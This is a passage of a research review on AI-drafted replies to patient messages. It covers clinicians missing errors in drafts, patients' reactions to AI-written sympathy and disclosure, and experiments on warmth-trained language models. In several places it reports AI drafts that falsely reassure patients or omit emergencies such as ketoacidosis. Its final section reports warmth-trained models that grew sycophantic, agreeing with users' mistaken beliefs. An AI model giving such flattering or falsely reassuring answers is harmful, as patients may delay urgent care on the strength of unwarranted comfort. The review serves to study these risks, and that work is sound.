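- A reply about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis gave general advice about stomach viruses. In ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, and the child needs emergency treatment. The parent would have had a harmless explanation and a reason to wait.

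Only five of the 20 physicians flagged that the draft didn't mention ketoacidosis. To catch this omission, like the one in the draft to the dizzy woman, a reviewer has to think of a disease that the draft leaves out.

Omissions are hard to spot in other AI-drafted text too. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* also describes a test of AI note-takers, in which researchers found 127 errors in 31 of 44 draft notes. Omissions were the most common type. *For the record*, a review of such tools, explains that to catch an omission, a reviewer must notice that something is missing rather than correct existing text. It also cites a study in which human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. So review can work very well, at least when the reviewer can compare the text with what they know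 was said. Reviewers of portal messages can't make that comparison for questions the draft failed to ask, because they haven't heard the patient answer them.

In a survey afterward, 90% of the MedStar physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them empathetic and 75% called them safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one bad message, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just missed an error. Surveys of clinicians' satisfaction therefore can't replace testing whether they catch errors.

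The experiment had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, and some physicians might have blamed a stomach virus even without a draft. The two-thirds figure therefore measures how often errors got past review, but doesn't show how many of those errors the drafts caused.

### How a draft changes the reply

An earlier experiment compared replies written with and without AI drafts. Chen, Guevara and colleagues described it in *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), which The Lancet Digital Health published in 2024. They created 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a short medical history and a message. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages unaided, then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 new messages. The oncologists did not know who had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they thought a human had.

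The oncologists judged 58% of the drafts acceptable without edits and 82% unlikely to cause harm. They said that any harm would be severe for 7.1% of the drafts and fatal for 0.6%. The danger came most often from drafts that didn't tell the patient to seek care immediately, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study. This is the kind of error most likely to falsely reassure a patient.

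Edited replies were much more like GPT-4's drafts than like the replies oncologists wrote unaided. Unaided replies averaged 34 words, drafts 169 and edited replies 160. Physicians who were not in the experiment also labeled each reply for ten kinds of content, such as education, self-care advice and instructions to come in. The overall mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts, but clearly differed from that in the unaided replies.

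Some of that similarity is harmless. An oncologist who has time to write only 34 words may be glad to send a longer explanation, and Chen and colleagues think drafts could combine better information with less work. But when working from a draft, the oncologists were less likely to promise a clinical action, such as a prescription or test. They were also less likely to tell patients to come in urgently, though this difference was significant in only one of the two sets of replies analyzed.

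Those losses are better evidence that the drafts influenced medical judgment, because a physician who thinks a patient should come in today has reason to say so even in a short message. MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* describes the worry that physicians may "adopt the assessment by the LLM" instead of just using the model to phrase their own.

GPT-4's drafts contained more safety-net advice, such as telling patients to get in touch if their symptoms get worse, than the oncologists' unaided replies. That advice could help patients, but it is a poor substitute for telling them to come in that day when they already need to be seen.

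The drafts also made the oncologists' replies more alike in content, but not in how they judged urgency. When two oncologists answered the same message, their chance-corrected agreement on content averaged 0.10 without drafts and 0.52 with them. Their agreement on whether to see the patient the same day fell from 0.41 to 0.24. This comparison covers only 56 messages, so the fall may be noise, but there is no sign that the drafts made the same-day decision, the most important one, more consistent.

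The oncologists made larger changes to drafts they considered harmful, and "to come in" was among the phrases they added most often. All six wrote unaided before they edited drafts, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference between the two stages.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A physician who sends the outdated vaccine advice makes an error of commission. A physician who accepts the draft's suggestion of a stomach virus and so overlooks ketoacidosis makes both errors.

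Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A reviewer can anchor on a draft while editing it heavily, for example by rewriting every sentence about the stomach virus without asking whether the child has one. Researchers can measure the pull of advice when the answer is a number:

Weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

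Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). If a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, a tool estimates 2%, and the doctor settles on 6%, the weight is (6 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10), or 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which the average was about 0.54. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is good and independent of the doctor's own estimate, but dangerous if the advice is wrong and the doctor can't tell.

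Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct assessment after seeing bad advice.

That 7% is far below the two-thirds of errors that the MedStar physicians missed, partly because it is a narrower measure. Rosbach and colleagues counted only correct judgments that the AI reversed, whereas Biro and colleagues counted every missed error, including any that a physician would have overlooked alone. A reviewer usually records no judgment before reading a draft reply, so nobody can tell which kind of miss occurred.

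Effects are larger when machines are wrong more often. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

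In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at scans on which an AI had missed the cancer. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a warning to mean there was no cancer. If reviewers treat drafts the same way, a calm message about a stomach virus could make them less likely to consider ketoacidosis than if they had no draft.

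Drafts may also change what reviewers believe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and the opinions they expressed and held both moved toward the chatbot's. The study did not involve clinicians, but a clinician who keeps reading that dizziness "usually settles" might become more inclined to think so.

### When drafts made answers safer

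An experiment in India gives the best evidence in favor of drafts. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, gave nine ophthalmologists 144 common questions about cataract surgery that patients had asked a hospital chatbot. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another directly edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to revise its draft. Two other doctors then rated each of the 432 answers without knowing which method had produced it.

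| | Writing | Editing | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Drafts changed | No draft | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |

Answers that began as drafts scored significantly better for accuracy, completeness and safety. The answers doctors wrote unaided were short, and some doctors worried that they had forgotten something. A missing instruction can harm a patient whoever omits it, so a reviewed draft should be compared with what the same clinician would have written without it.

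Each method had its own errors. When doctors edited directly, nine answers ended up with grammar or punctuation mistakes or informal phrasing. When they gave instructions, the model five times didn't do exactly what they asked. One doctor told it to remove the third sentence and it deleted the second. The screen highlighted every change, which helped doctors notice such mistakes, but a doctor who didn't look could have sent an answer with the wrong sentence deleted.

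A patient asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, and the model's draft falsely reassured them that surgeons do not. A doctor who edited the draft changed this to say that surgeons use needles for some steps. Another doctor, who was instructing the model, told it only to "remove the first sentence", which deletes the false statement without telling the patient the truth.

Doctors also left advice they disagreed with in the drafts. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but accepted the draft's one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said the model's answers "can manipulate our thinking". The difference over hair washing may be a matter of local custom, but a doctor applying the same standard would also accept "this usually settles", since it is true of many patients.

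These questions were general and came without a patient's chart, so they could hardly involve a hidden danger like ketoacidosis in a particular child. The raters were colleagues from the same hospital, and some may have preferred longer answers. The experiment shows that drafts can improve routine information, which does not contradict the MedStar finding that physicians miss a rare emergency.

### Whether sympathy lowers a reviewer's guard

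Fluent writing might make automation bias worse because people often take confident, polished prose as a sign of competence. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German trainees in general practice, some trainees said that fluent and plausible answers could cause bias. Three recalled cases where a model's answer had almost influenced them strongly.

Sympathy could add to this. "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening" acknowledges the patient's worry, and a hurried reviewer may feel that the draft has also taken the symptom seriously. A draft can do the first without the second, as the one to the dizzy woman shows. A kind message may also be more pleasant to send, as one San Diego physician remarked.

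The opposite effect is also possible. Physicians who find drafts "overly nice" may read effusive ones more suspiciously, or discard them. In that case, a cool, factual draft with the same mistaken prognosis would be more dangerous.

None of the experiments on patient messages compared a warm draft with a plain one containing the same error, so they don't show whether warmth makes clinicians more likely to miss errors. Sánchez calls the broader idea that fluent, assured language increases automation bias plausible, but says the studies the review identified did not test it directly. In the MedStar survey, most physicians found the drafts empathetic and most missed the errors, but the same physicians read all the drafts and nobody varied the tone, so the survey can't show whether tone played a part.

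### Why the percentages don't multiply

Combining the results illustrates why a modest error rate still matters when review is weak, but it doesn't give an estimate of risk for any hospital. Suppose 7% of drafts are unsafe and reviewers miss 70% of those. Out of 1,000 drafts, 70 would be unsafe, reviewers would fix 21, and 49 would go out, so about 5% of sent messages would be unsafe.

The 7% comes from the oncologists' ratings of how severe any harm would be. They also rated 18% of the drafts as having a medium or high chance of causing harm, so a different definition of "unsafe" gives a much larger number. More importantly, the oncologists were reviewers themselves and could label a draft dangerous only if they noticed the danger, so the 7% leaves out whatever they missed. Applying a miss rate to the 7% makes little sense because reviewers had already found those dangers.

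The miss rate is an average over four errors in primary care, including a misspelled medicine, so it may not apply to a cancer patient whose fever needs same-day treatment.

Clinicians and models may also fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures in which clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, which can happen when some cases are hard for both.

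Shared blind spots can also lead a hospital to overestimate what it gains from a better model. Imagine that 50 of 70 unsafe drafts involve a rare illness, and reviewers miss 45 of them. The other 20 contain blunders that contradict the chart, and reviewers miss four. The overall miss rate is 49 out of 70, or 70%. If a new model makes no blunders but is no better with rare illnesses, unsafe drafts fall from 70 to 50. Applying the old miss rate would give 35 missed drafts, but reviewers would still miss 45, because the new model eliminated only the errors they usually caught.

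Finally, the calculation assumes that clinicians use every draft. If they start only a fifth of their replies from a draft, as in several hospitals, 49 unsafe messages per 1,000 drafts becomes about 10 per 1,000 replies. The rate would be lower still if clinicians tended to discard the dangerous drafts.

### What might differ in a real clinic

All these experiments are small. If 15 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%. Even a 53% miss rate is poor for an emergency in a child. The small number of errors tested is a more serious limit, because having a thousand physicians review the same four bad drafts would reveal little about how often they miss other errors.

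Simulated patients could bias the results in either direction. Physicians may take less care when nobody can be hurt. They also can't make a phone call or use what they remember about a patient, though physicians who cover for colleagues often don't know the patient in real life either. But volunteers who know that researchers will examine their work may read more closely than usual.

None of the participants was answering a live inbox between appointments, which probably made the task easier. Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under time pressure for half of the images. Time pressure did not make them reverse correct judgments more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when they followed bad advice. In a message about a possible clot, a larger error might mean telling the patient "mention it at your next visit" instead of "come in tomorrow".

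The models in these studies are old by late 2026 standards, and current ones may produce fewer drafts like the one about ketoacidosis. But the MedStar experiment tested whether physicians notice a bad draft, which depends less on the model's age. Four of the 18 drafts were bad, yet Biro and colleagues suspected that the run of good ones had dulled the physicians' attention, and a better model would make bad drafts even rarer.

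Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the MedStar experiment with newer models as of late 2026. In the closest newer trial, which concerned diagnosis, researchers gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional access to GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, they inserted serious errors into the model's advice on three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Amoei and colleagues report that those who received the flawed advice were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate.

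### Remedies aimed at reviewers

All 44 physicians in that trial had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, so training did not fully protect them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. Still, a hospital can't count on a short course on the drafting tool to solve the problem.

Biro and Ratwani suggest, but did not test, highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines, so that physicians verify them. This might have exposed the misspelled medicine, but it would not have helped with ketoacidosis, because the draft did not mention it. Highlighting could make omissions harder to notice if reviewers treat unmarked text as safe, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done with scans the AI did not flag.

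The model could also explain its drafts, though explanations have had mixed results in other fields. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase people's reliance on bad advice, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer could easily check a link to the blood pressure reading behind a reassuring sentence, whereas a fluent paragraph on why dizziness tends to pass would mostly add more claims for the reviewer to believe.

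Cognitive forcing functions are more demanding than the timed delay Selinger proposes, because they require a person to think before accepting an answer, for example by making a decision before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance, but Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. That trial predates drafting tools, and it taught students to question their first impressions, which is different from withholding a machine's suggestion until they have formed one.

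Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge first, or at least in parallel, and treat disagreement with the AI as a warning. They cite a trial of doctors working with a model. In 58 sampled cases, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. Here the model was following the clinician, but the result shows how easily a second opinion stops being independent. If the reviewer and the draft still disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to another clinician instead of letting either one prevail.

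For a portal message, judging first could take only a few words. Before seeing the draft about the dizzy woman, the nurse might have to type "ask about fainting, check pulse, call today". A draft that reads "this usually settles" would then visibly conflict with the nurse's own plan. The nurse could still forget to ask about fainting, but not because the draft had made the question seem unnecessary.

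Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their judgment in every case, but this takes time, which hospitals bought the tool to save. A clinic might tolerate the extra step only for messages that report a new or worsening symptom and skip it for refills and appointments. A person or software would then have to sort the messages correctly, and a parent's note about a child with an upset stomach might not look urgent.

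## How patients respond to AI-written sympathy

When a reviewer misses a mistaken comforting sentence, the patient is the last person who could catch it. Few studies test whether patients do. Most measure how warm a message sounds or how satisfied people are with it, and AI-written text usually scores well on both. High scores don't show that the comfort was justified, and drafts with unjustified comfort may even score higher.

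### Kinder than volunteers on Reddit

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 questions at random from a Reddit forum where physicians answer strangers' medical questions. They put the same questions to ChatGPT, and clinicians rated both sets of answers without knowing who had written them. The clinicians judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026).

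Many similar studies followed, but this design can't show how patients would compare an AI draft with a message from their own doctor. The raters had not asked the questions themselves. The physicians were unpaid volunteers writing to strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. The raters also scored the chatbot higher on the quality of its information, but an overall score doesn't show whether a particular comforting sentence was true.

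Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies comparing AI replies with clinicians' and pooled 13 of them. Howick, who cites this review, is a co-author. On average, AI replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI reply would outscore a random clinician's about 73% of the time. However, four of the studies relied on Reddit, and 14 used unvalidated empathy scales, often a single question. Many raters were clinicians, students or people standing in for patients.

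The one study with a validated scale found a much smaller difference. In it, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated answers by ChatGPT and by neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher, and satisfaction did not differ significantly. Richter and colleagues also describe a comparison in which gastroenterologists scored 3.95 out of 5 for empathy and ChatGPT scored 3.98. On excerpts from longer exchanges, ChatGPT was less empathetic.

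*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports a newer pooled estimate, by Desmond Ong and colleagues, of 0.54 standard deviations from 19 results. The paper's own readers rated three models between 4.14 and 4.20 and human writers 3.71.

The size of AI's advantage in empathy ratings depends on who wrote the human replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants read replies truthfully labelled with their source. On a seven-point scale, they rated AI replies 0.83 points higher for empathy than replies by undergraduates, but only 0.18 points higher than a selection of good human replies, some written by trained crisis responders. A hospital whose clinicians already write warmly therefore has less to gain from AI drafts.

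Few of these studies rate drafts that a clinician has revised, which are what patients would receive. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* did so for explanations of end-of-life care. Thirty health professionals gave high empathy scores to an estimated 85.2% of the revised drafts, 43.0% of the texts physicians wrote alone and 42.1% of the unrevised AI texts. Revision seems to have added warmth, but empathy scores don't measure whether it also removed errors.

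### What Duke's patients preferred

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed people closer to the real recipients. In late 2023 they wrote to the 2,511 members of the volunteer advisory committee of Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded. Of the committee's members, 96% are current or former patients.

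Over three weeks, the researchers sent each respondent three invented exchanges: a request for a refill, a question about a side effect, and a scan showing possible cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote the reply, which came with a notice that a human wrote it, a notice that AI wrote it, or no notice. The three topics, two authors and three notice conditions made 18 versions. Some notices were false, which let the researchers measure the effect of the words separately from the effect of the notice.

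Respondents preferred the AI's text whatever the topic and whatever they were told about the author. On five-point scales, it scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for feeling cared for. Telling respondents that AI had written the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with telling them a human had, and by 0.09 compared with not naming an author. When told the author was AI, 78% were satisfied, compared with 82% when told it was a human. Replies with no named author did about as well as those credited to a human, perhaps because patients assume a human author unless told otherwise.

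Cavalier and colleagues conclude that hospitals should disclose AI drafting, because disclosure lowers satisfaction only slightly and patients have a right to know. In a follow-up survey, respondents ranked five possible notices. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting it. Respondents may have liked it partly because it still names the doctor as the writer, which would be untrue if the doctor had approved an AI draft unchanged.

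Respondents preferred warm text, but physicians had already checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the survey can't show how patients respond to false reassurance. Cavalier and colleagues also suggest that patients don't have automation bias, because they prefer messages they believe came from their clinician. But respondents rated their satisfaction, not whether they would follow the advice. A patient who distrusts AI may still trust an AI-written message with her doctor's name on it.

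### The same words under another name

Matan Rubin and colleagues tested the effect of labels more thoroughly in nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. In the basic design, people described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply. The researchers told half of them that another person had written it, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*.

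In one of the studies, with 725 people, replies credited to a human scored 0.34 standard deviations higher for empathy than those credited to AI. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer model and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47. Both of Zhao's groups still rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so people who were told the replies came from AI valued the sympathy less but still valued it.

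Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered readers' ratings most when the reply expressed shared feeling or care. When a reply mainly showed understanding of what the person felt, readers rated it almost the same whether it was labeled as AI or human. If this holds in medicine, telling patients that AI wrote a message would lower their ratings of "I'm so sorry you're feeling this way" more than their ratings of an explanation of why a higher dose can cause dizziness.

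Patients may also think somewhat less of medical explanations they believe came from AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated the same advice as less empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28) when they believed it came from AI. Ratings fell just as much when the advice was credited to a human working with AI. That is the most accurate label for a reviewed draft, so patients may not think much better of a hospital for reviewing its AI drafts.

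Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused the Reddit answers that Ayers and colleagues had collected. They showed each of 1,454 American adults one answer, told them that either a physician or a chatbot had written it, and asked them to imagine being the patient. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Real author | Stated author | Empathy | Trust |
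|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Chatbot text under a physician's name scored highest on both measures. Adding the physician's name to the same chatbot answers raised trust in them by 0.36 points. Patients receive this combination when a clinician signs an AI draft without disclosing that AI wrote it, which California allows for reviewed messages.

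Experiments disagree about how people respond when messages are correctly labeled as written by AI or a human. In the table, the correctly labeled chatbot still scores higher than the correctly labeled physician. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and humans. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study of therapy transcripts in which revealing who wrote each text reversed the ranking and put the human text ahead.

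The label sometimes has little effect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people to rate advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. GPT-4's advice scored 0.41 standard deviations higher for quality, and the label made no significant difference. These people were judging advice meant for somebody else, whereas Rubin's participants were reading replies to their own troubles and may have cared more about who wrote them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the label did affect readers of the Reddit answers, who were also outsiders.

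In the first three of their studies, Wenger and colleagues found that participants chose a sympathetic reply from a human over one from an AI 57% to 62% of the time, though they rated the AI replies higher when they chose them. Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, even though they knew it was an AI. This complicates Perry's proposal that people value empathy for the effort it takes. Replies that seemed to take more effort did get higher ratings, but people apparently judged effort by the text.

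Patients who aren't told that AI wrote a message usually can't identify it reliably. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a survey in which 392 laypeople identified the author correctly about 65% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In a pilot, five patient advisors could not tell human from AI for 76% of messages. A hospital that doesn't disclose its use of AI may therefore keep the full value of the sympathy, at least until patients become suspicious. Wenger and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers found replies presented as human less empathic the more they suspected AI editing, although Zhao found no significant effect of this kind.

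### AI help for people who comfort strangers

The peer-support trial that Lantos discusses tested a program called HAILEY. According to *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022), the program edits what the volunteer has written instead of writing a reply from scratch, because its developers considered mental health too risky for AI to replace people. The volunteer decides what to say before seeing the AI's wording, as Selinger recommends for doctors.

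Assisted replies received higher empathy ratings, but those ratings don't measure whether someone in distress would value a reply as much after learning that AI helped write it. They also don't resolve the question of consent, since the volunteer knows that a program suggested the wording but the reader may not.

For a few days, Koko, an online service where people ask other users for emotional support, let helpers generate replies with GPT-3 and then edit, send or reject them, much as clinicians do with drafts. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that the company had supported about 4,000 people this way. Morris wrote that users had rated the AI-assisted messages "significantly higher" than purely human ones, but that "it didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped, according to Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after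 experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*. He added, "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

Many readers thought this meant Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that users were told about the bot when they joined, and that each assisted message was labeled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", as Gizmodo reported. Morris also argued that consent was unnecessary because users had accepted the standard user agreement, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023). The ethicist Arthur Caplan said it was unclear whether users had known or consented, and called the experiment "highly unethical" if they hadn't. He said such a test should require clear consent from people with mental health problems.

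Morris's two accounts are hard to reconcile. If every message carried the notice, users gave their high ratings after being told about the bot. If the ratings fell only once users "learned" about it, many had presumably missed or misunderstood the notice. Either way, a line of text on a message is weak evidence that the recipient understands it, let alone agrees to it. Koko is also poor evidence that disclosure ruins sympathy. Morris described the loss of value in a few tweets, and later told Gizmodo that the company had ended the test because it "felt kind of sterile", which is a judgment about the product rather than about the effect of disclosure.

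### Why patients are poor checkers of comfort

Patients can judge whether a message feels kind, but to judge whether its reassurance is warranted, they would often need the medical knowledge they wrote in to get. A woman who writes in about dizziness may not realize that "this is very common and usually settles" might not apply to her if she has fainted. She could more easily check "The doctor is keeping a close eye on you", but only by waiting to see whether anyone calls.

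The most direct evidence comes from a German study, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, in which patients rated answers to 100 real questions from an online platform. GPT-4 and a panel of specialists had each answered every question, and the researchers had removed phrases that would identify the chatbot. Physicians considered a small number of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful. According to Richter and colleagues, the patients couldn't tell which ones and rated even those highly. This is a reason not to rely on patients to spot harmful answers, but it isn't a reason to prefer human text, because the physicians found fewer harmful suggestions in ChatGPT's answers than in the specialists'.

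Readers also judge accuracy partly by who they think wrote the text. When raters learned who had written the therapy transcripts, they rated the human text more favorably for factual correctness as well as empathy. A doctor's signature can therefore make a mistaken prognosis more believable, even if the doctor barely read the message.

Satisfaction scores have the same weaknesses. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* compared the satisfaction of 30 laypeople with clinicians' ratings of the same replies. The laypeople were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians' replies in every specialty, but their scores did not correspond to clinical quality. They were most satisfied with the AI's answers about cardiology, whereas the clinicians rated the answers about endocrinology highest for information and empathy. Satisfaction with clinicians'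 replies was also linked to the length of the reply.

Some of the features that earn high ratings can also mislead. Ruben and colleagues had 11 assistants code the Reddit answers without knowing who had written them. On a three-point scale, the chatbot's answers contained more validation than the physicians' (1.81 against 1.19), more reassurance (1.75 against 1.46) and more praise for seeking help (1.26 against 1.09). Chatbot answers with more of these relationship-building features overall received higher empathy ratings. The chatbot also encouraged follow-up far more often, which may well protect patients. But the researchers had left out answers that asked the patient for more information, so the study did not test how readers would rate a reply that asks about fainting before offering comfort.

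The coders measured how much reassurance an answer contained, not whether it was true. One published pair of answers, for example, responded to a 28-year-old with high blood pressure who was waiting for tests for a narrowed aorta and had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. The physician explained sensibly why an average doesn't predict one person's future, but then promised, "you will not drop dead suddenly", because complications would give warning. The same answer listed a tear in the aorta, which can come without warning, among the ways the condition kills. The physician's reassurance was riskier than ChatGPT's answer, which said it was difficult to tell from the information given and recommended a thorough evaluation.

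A clinic that uses satisfaction surveys to choose between messages could choose the more dangerous one. In an invented example, 100 patients write about dizziness after a change of dose, and five of them have a dangerous heart rhythm. The clinic tells all 100 that dizziness usually settles and surveys them that evening. Ninety say they are satisfied, including the five, who don't yet know that the message was wrong. If the clinic had instead asked about fainting and told everyone to come in for a pulse check, perhaps only 75 would have been satisfied, since most people would rather not hear that they need a visit.

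Google's chatbot studies suggest that patients don't always prefer being soothed to being asked questions. A general survey question about satisfaction doesn't separate feeling relieved from receiving good care. A survey could also ask whether the message explained what to watch for, which patients can judge better than whether a prognosis is correct. Developers who train models on users' approval risk building the same confusion between relief and good care into the drafts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong said that validating language "in the wrong context, could actually be very harmful".

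### Delayed care, anxiety and other outcomes

None of these studies links AI-written comfort to delayed care or to lasting changes in anxiety. Richter and colleagues searched for research published up to March 2025 and found no study that followed patients over time. Every study they found examined a single exchange or a written scenario, and none measured long-term trust. Most of the raters read answers to other people's questions, so they had no symptom of their own to ignore or act on.

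The most closely related results are about patients' understanding. Richter and colleagues summarize a study in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and the time doctors needed to explain the results fell from 35 minutes to 10. Patients benefited from the clearer explanations, but the study doesn't show what happens when a message soothes them without explaining anything.

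The older research on cancer scares makes delay plausible, but the live pilots did not measure what patients did after reading a drafted message, so they cannot show whether it has that effect.

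## Experiments on warmth, agreement and false reassurance in language models

The experiments on clinicians did not isolate the effect of a draft's warmth, which is easier to test in models. Researchers can train one copy of a model to sound warm, ask it and the original the same questions, and count the errors. In the main experiment of this kind, the warm models made more errors than the originals, and the gap was widest when users were sad or mistaken.

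Researchers use "sycophancy" for several failures that have different consequences for a patient. If the dizzy woman writes that the higher dose must be to blame and the draft accepts this, it may be agreeing with a false belief. If the draft praises her for stopping her beta-blocker, it validates a risky act. If she has fainted and the draft tells her that dizziness usually settles, it gives her unwarranted reassurance. Most experiments measure only agreement with a false belief, because researchers can score it against a known answer.

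### Five models trained to sound warmer

In the main experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the University of Oxford retrained GPT-4o and four models that anyone can download and modify (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small and Qwen-2.5-32B). They published the results in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

The researchers took their training material from a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They chose 1,617 conversations, spread evenly across factual questions, requests for advice, creative writing and other uses. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 3,667 model answers in these conversations to sound warmer, adding empathy, informal wording and validating language. The researchers told it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged, and compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals as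 a check. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate the warm answers.

To confirm that the models had become warmer, the researchers scored how much more likely the models' text was to follow a phrase like "My friend said" than one like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new answers warmer. The original and warm models then answered the same questions from four standard tests.

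| Test | What it covers | Increase in wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any average in the table, so anyone who reads only the abstract will overestimate the effect on a plain question.

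Some of the errors could hurt someone. Most models describe the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack as a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user deferred to the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and statements about how much was at stake left the gap almost unchanged. Patients who write about a new symptom are often frightened, but the researchers did not test fear.

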